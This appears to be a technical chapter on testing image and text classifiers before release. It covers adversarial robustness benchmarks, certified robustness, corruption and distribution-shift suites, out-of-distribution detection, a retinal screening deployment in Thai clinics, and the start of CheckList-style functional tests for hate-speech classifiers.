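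An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because each attack can miss weaknesses that others find. Square, a black-box attack, can succeed against a model with masked gradients, but it may miss weaknesses that a gradient-based attack would find at once. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives results for each attack on a face-recognition model with a privacy defence. With a budget of 0.031, the model kept 88.8% accuracy against Square, 16.9% against FAB and 0.9% against each version of PGD. Its accuracy against all four together was 0%, so a tester who had run only Square would have passed a model with no robustness at that budget.

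Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points. They recommended it as the minimum test for a new defence. AutoAttack tailors each perturbation to the classifier but uses the same four methods against every defence, so it is not an adaptive attack.

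### The leaderboard and its upper bounds

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers with AutoAttack. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. This means the attack may change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The budget is a convention that goes back to Madry and colleagues and was not derived from what an attacker can do.

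In April 2026 the leading model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, so it failed on about one image in four when the changes were almost invisible. Defences had improved since the early model that Madry and colleagues trained, which scored 44.04% under attack on the same leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the leading model classified 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and 42.66% under attack.

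Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, because an image counts as robust even if the attack merely missed a change that would make the model misclassify it. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

The second-placed model shows how much this rule matters. Its developers took the leading model and added MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The modified model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.57 points. An attack using a smooth approximation of the operator lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the model without MeanSparse. Another entry added a neural ODE, a layer that models continuous change, to an older defence. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but attackers lowered this to 64.20%, partly by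 reusing damaging images they had generated on the older model. The table also includes k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that silences all but the strongest signals in each layer, and ClusTR, which trains the network to cluster its inputs.

| CIFAR-10 model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Leading model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
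| Older defence with neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ClusTR is one of four defences from 2019 and 2020 that score below 2% on the leaderboard. Two of the other three had passed peer review at major conferences.

The scores near the top of the rankings are also less precise than their two decimals suggest. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone gives a score near 74% a margin of about 0.9 points either way. This error partly cancels when two models are tested on the same images, but a release gate set at 73.5% would require more precision than the test provides.

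RobustBench acknowledges that adaptive attacks take time and cannot follow a standard procedure. It argues that AutoAttack alone is accurate enough for most models if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it accepts. This argument does not cover unusual defences, so a developer who uses one needs a tester who will study it.

### Testing more than one budget

A classifier's robust accuracy can be high at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and drop sharply at 9/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose reporting robust accuracy at every budget. Their method uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each image that fools the classifier, rather than any such change within a fixed limit. Suppose the smallest changes that fool a classifier on four images are 2/255, 6/255, 9/255 and 12/255. Its robust accuracy is then 75% at a budget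 of 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 10/255. Plotting robust accuracy against budget gives the robustness–perturbation curve.

Different attacks find the smallest change on different images, so the researchers combined several. They started with seven attacks, some with random restarts or particular target labels. A greedy procedure repeatedly gave more computation to the attack that most improved the estimated curves per extra query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They used 17 defended models to choose combinations that make 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested the combinations on 13 others.

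With 12,000 queries, the combination traced the curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 new models when the budget limited the change to each pixel. At the single conventional budget, it did slightly worse than AutoAttack, matching or beating it on only 5 of the 13 models and leaving robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. So AutoAttack is still a good choice for a gate with one fixed budget of this kind. The new method's advantage is in describing the rest of the curve and robustness under other measures of distance.

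Robustness rankings changed a good deal with the perturbation budget. Under one distance measure, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the budgets tested. Some of this movement was inevitable, because at very small budgets a ranking by robustness is almost a ranking by ordinary accuracy. Swaps above the conventional budget would matter more to someone worried about stronger attackers, but the researchers found only a few pairs of defences that changed places there.

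The choice of distance made a larger difference. The ℓ∞ measure, used for the 8/255 budget, limits the largest change to any pixel. The ℓ1 measure adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels. The ℓ2 measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The next table gives robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 models under each measure, with 12,000 queries.

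| Changes used in training | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The model in the top row had the best ℓ∞ curve of the 20, but an attack that concentrates its changes on a few pixels fools it on more than 90% of images. Talluri cites a worse result from Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of these for each model, accuracy was below random guessing.

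Curves can reduce the computation a gate needs. If a developer has measured the current model with 12,000 queries and a candidate's curve is already lower everywhere after 4,000, the developer can reject the candidate without running the rest, because further queries can only lower its curve. A higher curve does not justify acceptance, since the remaining queries might still lower it. Even rejection assumes that the current model's curve is accurate, and a better attack could lower that curve too.

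All the attacks in the pool follow the gradient, so the method is not a fair test of a defence that masks the gradient. A release gate would still need a gradient-free attack such as Square, or an attack adapted to the defence.

### Looking for the weakest cases

Curves still average over images. Jung and Szyller try to reach the worst cases directly with an audit that uses planted images, which they call canaries. The audit found weak points that barely showed up in robust accuracy.

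To choose the canaries, the auditor trains a reference model. For each training image, the margin m is the correct label's raw output minus the strongest wrong label's. The auditor estimates the lowest margin an attack with perturbation budget ε could reach as m − ε × (the sum of the absolute slopes of m over all pixels). For the two-pixel knife, the margin is 0.20 and the slopes add up to 9, so a budget of 0.03 gives 0.20 − 0.27 = −0.07. The images with the lowest estimates become canaries, each labeled with its strongest wrong label. After training, the auditor uses PGD to try to restore the correct label.

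With ordinary adversarial training, PGD restored 61.13% of the learned canaries within half the usual budget. When canaries made up 1% of the training images, three adversarial training methods had similar robust accuracies of 51.31%, 52.72% and 49.79%, but PGD restored 91.10%, 88.59% and 64.29% of their canaries respectively. The method with the lowest robust accuracy did best on the audit because PGD restored the smallest share of its canaries.

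The restoration rates are hard to interpret. The canary's visible content still supports its original label, so the attack is pushing the model back towards the right answer. The rates also exclude canaries whose false labels the model never learned, which were about a third of them for the first method and 2% for the third. The auditor has to plant images and retrain, so the audit tests a training procedure more than the particular model a developer wants to release. An outside tester who receives only the finished model cannot run this audit.

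### Certified robustness

An attack can show that an image is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. Certified robustness requires a proof that no change within a stated distance will alter the classifier's answer. For the two-pixel filter, changing each pixel by at most ε can lower the margin by at most 9ε. The knife's margin is 0.20, so no attack can succeed with a budget below 0.20/9, or about 0.022. This distance is the knife's certified radius.

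Neural networks need more elaborate methods, such as interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take and calculates the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest calculated output is above the highest for every other label, no perturbation within the pixel ranges can cause a misclassification, and the image gets a certificate. The calculation allows every unit to reach its extreme at once, so the ranges grow with each layer and many safe images fail to get a certificate.

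Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image cannot shift enough votes to overturn the result. This guarantee covers the voting procedure, not the underlying network, and holds only with high probability because the votes are a sample.

Proofs and attacks together can place a model's true robust accuracy within a narrow range. One model on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy on the test images lies within that 0.4-point range. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the leader's figure. Most models near the top of the leaderboard have no comparable proof, and their true robustness could be well below their published scores.

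A certificate covers one image, one measure of distance and one radius. It does not cover changes such as rotating the image or sticking a patch on it. It guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same within that radius, but the answer may be wrong, so testers count an image towards certified accuracy only if the answer is also correct. High certified accuracy on test images does not guarantee anything about future images, which may come from a different source.

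An average certified radius can hide weak cases too. Jung and Szyller found that randomised smoothing gave an average certified radius of 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. An interval-based method gave about 4.6% of the canaries a radius of zero, which means no guarantee. No attack succeeded inside a positive certified radius, which is consistent with the proofs.

The software that produces the proofs can also be wrong. Talluri reports that the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established verification tools. A gate that accepts certificates should therefore still include attacks, since one successful attack inside a certified radius would reveal an error.

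### Preprocessing and realistic noise at CERN

Published tests usually attack a neural network on its own, but in deployment other software prepares the network's inputs, which can change the result completely. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, used the same kind of PGD search to test a classifier at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that reads sensor signals rather than photographs.

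The collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles away from the beam and into an absorber. Each crystal works only at a precise angle, so operators rotate it while two detectors record radiation. The classifier takes a stretch of both signals and labels the crystal as steering particles properly, partly or not at all. Before classification, software rescales each stretch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros at the start of short stretches to reach a standard length.

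In the simplest test, PGD could change any number that enters the network by up to 0.12. Robust accuracy was 9.5%, which would fail almost any gate. But many of the changes were impossible because they altered the added zeros or produced signals with a nonzero mean, which the rescaling step would never output.

The researchers built the preprocessing into the attack and applied the noise to the original signals. To keep the noise realistic, they required most of the permitted change to follow a pattern shared by both detectors, since fluctuations in the beam affect both together. Only a small part could differ between detectors. They based these amounts on the noise in real recordings. Under this attack, accuracy on the 296 test stretches was 79.4%, compared with 93.9% without an attack.

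Leaving out a constraint can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. In a second software package, the full test measured robustness at 83.8%. The figure fell to 71.6% when the attack could alter the added zeros, then rose to 91.9% after the researchers discarded changes that could not occur in service. The attack had produced impossible changes and missed possible ones, so filtering its results does not replace running an attack limited to realistic changes.

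A few more rounds of training on attacked signals raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% with twice the noise. Accuracy on unaltered signals rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, but that is a difference of about one stretch of signal in the test set, so the safer conclusion is that the extra training did not reduce it.

Operators watch how the classifier's answers change as the crystal turns, so an isolated error would probably not mislead them. Fink and colleagues therefore searched for a single pattern of noise that would fool the classifier repeatedly, and found one that hid the correct angle over consecutive stretches of a recording. They tested only one recording, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

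They did not attempt a formal proof. Rescaling involves division and square roots of quantities that depend on the input, which verification tools need special methods to handle. A proof about the network alone would have been easier, but it would have left out the rescaling, which is part of the system.

### Whether small changes matter

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that research on tiny perturbations had become disconnected from real security concerns, because attackers seldom need to keep an image nearly identical to the original. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and one who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it or choose a different picture. On this view, robust accuracy at 8/255 measures resistance to an attack that few people have a reason to use.

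Carlini and colleagues give the usual reply, that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. This is sound when the attacker controls the pixels, as when he uploads a file to a website, because he can then make small changes as easily as large ones. It is not sound when he controls only the scene in front of the camera, as the depot's smuggler does. The collider's classifier is a direct counterexample, although it had to handle natural noise rather than an attacker. It scored 9.5% against unrestricted small changes and 79.4% against noise that could really occur.

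Passing the minimum test offers little reassurance, because the best ℓ∞ model did so badly once the attacker could concentrate on a few pixels. RobustBench lists six uses for this kind of robustness, including security, making networks easier to interpret and improving how well they transfer to new tasks. The last two are good reasons for research but don't justify a pass threshold.

The test is easier to justify as a diagnostic. Small changes are clearly defined and rarely put the correct label in dispute, so researchers can tell a weak attack from a strong defence. They discovered gradient masking through this test and learned to check for it. Developers can also use it to compare two versions of a model under identical conditions. These uses don't depend on whether criminals adjust pixels by 3%. Malware and intrusion detection give clearer evidence of what criminals do, because defenders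 in those fields have records of real attacks.

Using the test as a release gate favours models that make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. When a figure was available for an undefended model with exactly the same architecture, the defended models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The newest defences lose less accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on unaltered images, but the best undefended classifier reached 99.5%, so the robust models made about 13 times as many errors, partly because of differences in architecture.

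For a website that screens uploaded pictures, lower accuracy on ordinary pictures may be acceptable, since anyone can alter a file before uploading it. At the depot, a gate based on robust accuracy at 8/255 would favour a filter that makes more mistakes on ordinary parcels but resists changes that no smuggler can make.

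## Image classifiers tested on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier often receives unusual images even when nobody is attacking it. The depot's new scanner might produce darker pictures, in which the filter misses knives it used to catch. Or a customer might post a kind of object that isn't in the training images, and the filter might label it confidently when it should pass the parcel to a person.

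Researchers call both shifted and unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution, and they use the same name for two tests that measure different abilities. A generalisation test checks whether the classifier stays correct when known categories look different, as they might in images from a new scanner. A detection test checks whether the classifier can tell that an input, such as a strange object, belongs to no known category and decline to answer.

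### Corrupted photographs

The best-known generalisation test is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It uses the test photographs of ImageNet, whose images are sorted into 1,000 categories. Software applies 15 types of corruption to each photograph at five levels of severity, making 75 corruptions in all. The types are grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. Developers may not train on these corruptions.

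The suite's error score compares a classifier with AlexNet, an early neural network. For one type of corruption, such as fog, the corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where Eₛ is the classifier's error rate at severity s and Aₛ is AlexNet's. If a classifier's five error rates in fog add up to 165% and AlexNet's add up to 330%, the corruption error is 50%. The overall score, mean corruption error, averages the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

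In 2019, ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, measured relative to AlexNet's error on the same corrupted images. On unaltered photographs, ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so its error was 55% of AlexNet's, and corruption removed much of that advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a version that first subtracts each network's ordinary error, to isolate the effect of corruption. By that measure, robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet. Plain error rates are more useful for a release gate than either score, because a team deploying a classifier doesn't need to know how it compares with AlexNet.

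Scores have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image model trained without labels, reports an error of 19.6% on ImageNet-C. But some of this progress may come from models having seen similar images in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that recent models learn from huge collections of web images, which include many blurred, noisy and compressed ones. They searched one such collection, LAION, and easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on those pictures can do well on ImageNet-C without being able to handle unfamiliar inputs.

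Their replacement suite uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another scatters small image patches over it like stickers. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and at the hardest level either people or a standard model can only guess. The classifier chooses among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat or chair. The team tested 58 image models and compared them with 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

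| Model or viewer | ImageNet accuracy (1,000 categories) | LAION-C accuracy (16 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| EVA02-L | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, trained on LAION | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 50.2% |
| Best student | not given | 55.2% |
| Average student | not given | 47.0% |

EVA02-L and ConvNeXt-B differ in accuracy by 2.5 points on ordinary photographs and 24.5 points on distorted ones, so a gate that tested only ordinary accuracy would rate them as nearly equal. The averages also leave out differences between types of distortion. BEiT-v2-L got 11.8% right when geometric shapes covered the picture and 43.8% when stickers did. ViT-L, which has similar ordinary accuracy, got 55.4% right with shapes and 22.4% with stickers.

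The best models beat the best student, but their scores may overstate how well they recognize objects. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models get the answer from what is left of the background. A depot filter that had learned to associate weapons with a certain kind of packaging could score well the same way, but could then miss weapons if smugglers changed the packaging.

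A developer could also pass a LAION-C gate by training a model on the suite's six distortions, which would then no longer be unfamiliar to it. When the team trained one model on them, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures redrawn as vertical lines. These gains show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify.

Suites with severity levels usually assume that a higher level makes an image harder. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a corruption benchmark for models that take both images and text, questions whether this holds for such models, which it describes as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". If the assumption fails, a tester can't save time by running only the highest level.

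### Corruptions in combination

ImageNet-C and LAION-C apply one distortion at a time, but a real camera can be out of focus in fog. *TestifAI* gives the example of a lane detector that handles fog or motion blur alone but fails when both occur.

A configuration σ lists a severity from 0 to 5 for each perturbation. For example, (2, 4, 2) might mean contrast at level 2, scale at level 4 and blur at level 2. The robustness score r(σ) is the classifier's accuracy with all of those changes applied together, and aggregate robustness is the average of these scores over the suite.

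Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% with a contrast change alone, 80% with a scale change alone and 70% with blur alone, for an average of 80%. If the three act independently, its accuracy with all of them at once is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. A gate that required an average of 75% over single corruptions would then pass a classifier that gets half its images wrong when all three occur together. Perturbations need not act independently, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and testing each one alone can't show which.

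Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Three perturbations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 configurations: the unaltered input, 15 single changes, 75 pairs and 125 triples. Testing 10,000 images in every configuration takes 2.16 million classifications. TestifAI runs only the singles and pairs, then trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the rest.

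The researchers checked the method's predictions against exhaustive tests on five tasks, including traffic signs, driving scenes and pairs of written questions. In the exhaustive tests, scores fell and varied more as more perturbations were combined. The error in predicted aggregate robustness was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer classifications. Predictions were worse when all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, where accuracy would matter most for a release gate. In those cases, the error in the average reached 0.109, or about 11 percentage points, on one task.

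An error of that size could turn a fail into a pass. A sensible use of the method is to find the combinations with the lowest predicted scores and then test the classifier on them. Someone also has to look at the resulting images, because a severe combination can leave an object that nobody could identify. The method can't replace a worst-case search, because it needs perturbations with a few meaningful levels of severity.

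### New photographs of familiar things

A generalisation test can also use new, unaltered photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to find out whether a decade of tuning against the same public test images had inflated scores. They repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images, now called ImageNet-V2, taking photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and having crowdworkers check the labels under the original instructions.

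Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models. Sampling error could explain only about one point. That left two suspects: the models had adapted to the old test images, or the new images were harder. The researchers separated these by comparing older models with newer ones. If adaptation were to blame, the newest models should have lost most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning on the old images. But the relationship was

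new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

so each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the test set was unlikely to have caused the drop in scores. They nearly recovered the original scores by choosing the easiest images from their pool of candidates, which suggests that small differences in how people selected the photographs caused the drop. Engstrom and colleagues later estimated that the new test itself accounted for less than 3.6 points of the drop.

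Researchers had reused ImageNet mostly to choose between designs and settings, and its rankings of models held up on ImageNet-V2. This is some evidence that old test suites remain useful for comparing models after such reuse, but it doesn't cover retraining on the exact inputs that a gate rejected. An absolute pass threshold can also be fragile. A gate set at 75% would have passed the best model on the old images and failed it on the new ones, although both sets were collected from the same website by the same method.

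ImageNet-A is a deliberate collection of hard cases, whereas ImageNet-V2 was meant to match the original's difficulty. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs from the web and removed every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They began with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. The filter left 8,925, a further step to vary the types of mistake left 1,452, and people then picked 80 clear ones. The full set has 7,500 images in 200 categories.

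Models that had played no part in the selection also failed. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, though it, like other ordinary classifiers of the time, would have scored around 90% on normal photographs in those categories. The graduate students who built the set scored roughly 90%. Many of the errors came from relying on backgrounds and textures, such as calling something a shovel because there was snow. In 2025, *DINOv3* reported 86.9% for its own model and 89.0% for a rival, PEcore, so the suite largely no longer distinguishes the best models from people.

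ImageNet-A includes only images that a classifier got wrong during filtering, so a model's score on it doesn't estimate the error rate in deployment. The test set is more useful for finding confusions to fix.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to measure how well a model's score on ordinary data predicts its score on other data. A reliable prediction would save developers a great deal of testing. Some of the data came from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications. One WILDS dataset tests a wildlife classifier on photographs from cameras in new locations. Another uses satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and images from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and scores a model only on the region of the world where its accuracy is worst.

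For many of these shifts, models lay close to a single line when the researchers plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data. R², a common measure of fit that equals 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing the design or adding more training data of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it.

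The line is straight only after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In a simplified model that the researchers analysed, each of two categories is a cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. Then, to a close approximation,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

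With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar data gets about 87% on shifted data, and one with 99% gets about 95%. The random movement barely matters when the data have many dimensions, because it is unlikely to align with any particular classifier's weakness. This no longer applies if an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, and the line can then disappear. So even where the line holds for new scanners, it is of little use for predicting accuracy against smugglers.

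The pattern doesn't always hold for natural changes either. In a WILDS dataset of tissue samples, the classifier must spot tumours in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Among the artificial corruptions, simple random noise broke the pattern on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. This agrees with the simplified model, but a developer can't use it to predict which real shifts will follow the pattern.

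Averaging can also make the relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data look more linear than it is. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted datasets and found coherent groups of images for which the relationship does not hold. The likely cause is spurious correlations, which are cues that help on familiar data but mislead elsewhere, such as snow in the background of a shovel photo. In chest X-rays, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average accuracy there looked good. Because the search was designed to find such groups, 75% is an extreme figure rather than a typical one, but it is still a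 strong reason to test at the second hospital.

### Declining to answer

A classifier that always chooses from its list of categories will be wrong about anything outside the list. A detector is meant to prevent these errors by scoring each input for unfamiliarity and flagging those that score high. The simplest detector treats low confidence from the classifier as a sign of unfamiliarity.

Benchmarks usually report two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag at least 95% of unfamiliar ones.

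Suppose the depot tests a detector on 100 familiar parcels, of which 80 score 0.1 and 20 score 0.7, and 100 unfamiliar ones, of which 90 score 0.9 and 10 score 0.5. There are 10,000 ways to pair an unfamiliar parcel with a familiar one. The unfamiliar parcel scores higher in all 9,000 pairs where it scored 0.9 and in 800 of the 1,000 where it scored 0.5, so AUROC is 0.98. But to flag at least 95 of the unfamiliar parcels, the depot must set the threshold below 0.5, and the detector then also flags 20 of the familiar ones, so FPR95 is 20%. At a million parcels a month, nearly all of them familiar, the depot would make about 200,000 needless inspections a month, even though the AUROC looks excellent.

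Some papers define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of familiar ones. For the same parcels, this FPR95 is 10%, so the definition has to be specified in the gate's criteria.

OpenOOD, a public benchmark, runs many detectors under common rules. Its current version separates near sets, whose images resemble the training categories, from far sets, whose images look quite different. *MOOD* (2026) summarises the results for image classifiers, reporting that detectors commonly exceed an AUROC of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, particularly on far sets, and that no detector is best everywhere. At an AUROC of 0.85, a detector wrongly orders 15% of pairs made up of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, an error rate that would be hard to accept at the depot.

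Near sets are harder than earlier tests that used textures or synthetic blobs as the unfamiliar images, because a detector can spot some of those from local patterns without recognising anything. Hendrycks and colleagues built a near set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories that a ResNet-50 had nonetheless labelled with high confidence. For example, it contains a tyrannosaur, while ImageNet includes the triceratops. Detection on ImageNet-O with DenseNet-121 was close to chance.

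*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) questions what a high score measures. It examined the far out-of-distribution sets traditionally paired with ImageNet and found a photograph that appears in both ImageNet and one of the supposedly unfamiliar collections, so a detector that accepts it is not making an error. On one similarity score, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the "unfamiliar" images passed a threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass. The paper recommends the current version of OpenOOD, which avoids these problems, but also finds that the best detector depends on the kind of images the classifier was built for.

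*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) criticises the way researchers often tune a detector on some images from an unfamiliar dataset and test it on others from the same dataset. The detector can then learn to recognise that dataset, perhaps by its lighting or image quality, and score higher without getting better at spotting anything else. When the study held out whole datasets from tuning, the gains from a series of increasingly elaborate detectors disappeared.

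The objection applies to a release gate. If the depot tunes its detector on freight from one new port and tests it on more freight from that port, a pass is evidence only about that port. The test should use freight from at least one port, and preferably several, that the developers have never seen, and the pass threshold should apply to the worst result.

### A retinal classifier in Thai clinics

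Google developed a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, and tested it on patients in Thailand before putting it into clinics. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All of the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess, so the comparison measured how well the classifier read usable photographs but not how often clinics would produce them.

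In use, the system refused to grade photographs that failed its quality check, and many did. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that conditions there affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Refusing was a reasonable safety measure, since a guess from a blurred photograph could leave a patient untreated, but someone still had to assess the patients whose photographs were refused.

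A later trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 eligible patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with retina specialists reviewing every image. The classifier's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. In total, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred because of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. This isn't a refusal rate, since it includes patients referred for disease. But accuracy is a poor guide to a clinic's workload, because nearly a third of patients needed a further appointment.

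A release gate that measures accuracy only on the photographs a classifier grades can favour a classifier that refuses more of them. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 photographs, one per patient, refuses 200 and grades 760 of the other 800 correctly. Its accuracy on the photographs it grades is 95%, but 76% of patients get a correct result. With a stricter quality check, it might refuse 400 and grade 588 of the other 600 correctly. Its accuracy would rise to 98%, but the share of patients with a correct result would fall to 58.8%. The gate should limit both the refusal rate and the error rate, and calculate each over all photographs taken, including those of poor quality.

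The right limit on refusals depends on what happens after one. If a nurse can retake the photograph in a minute, a clinic may accept frequent refusals. If the patient must travel to a hospital, the clinic may prefer a looser quality check, with a specialist reviewing doubtful cases. A published commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists more objective judgments of which images are ungradable as a possible advantage of the technology. A consistent check could help staff notice a faulty camera.

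Developers can answer both questions without a more sophisticated benchmark. Beede, quoted in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, urged developers to evaluate such systems in clinics before deploying them widely. A few weeks of photographs taken by each clinic's nurses with the clinic's camera would let the developer measure the refusal rate before any patient's care depended on the system.

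## Hate-speech classifiers tested on hand-written edge cases

Researchers test hate-speech classifiers by writing short sentences that they expect to be confusing. Each sentence checks one ability, such as telling an insult from a complaint about an insult, so that a wrong answer points to a particular fault.

### Functional testing

Software engineers check a program's functions by comparing its outputs with the expected ones, without looking at how it works inside. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this to language classifiers with a method called CheckList. The tester draws a table with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and a column for each of three types of test, then uses each cell as a prompt for writing cases. Their main example was sentiment analysis, which means classifying text as positive, negative or neutral.

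- A minimum-functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. "That cabin crew is extraordinary" should get the label positive.
- An invariance test applies a perturbation and expects the same answer. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not affect its sentiment.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the score one way, if it moves at all. Adding "You are extraordinary" to a tweet should not make its score noticeably more negative.

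Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same classifier, so a team can run them on unlabelled posts. Templates save work on minimum-functionality tests. For example, "I didn't love the food" becomes a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun, and ten entries per slot give 1,000 sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services were wrong at least 90% of the time. Swapping place names changed between 7% and 21% of their answers. In a separate trial, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people who tested without it.

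### Building HateCheck

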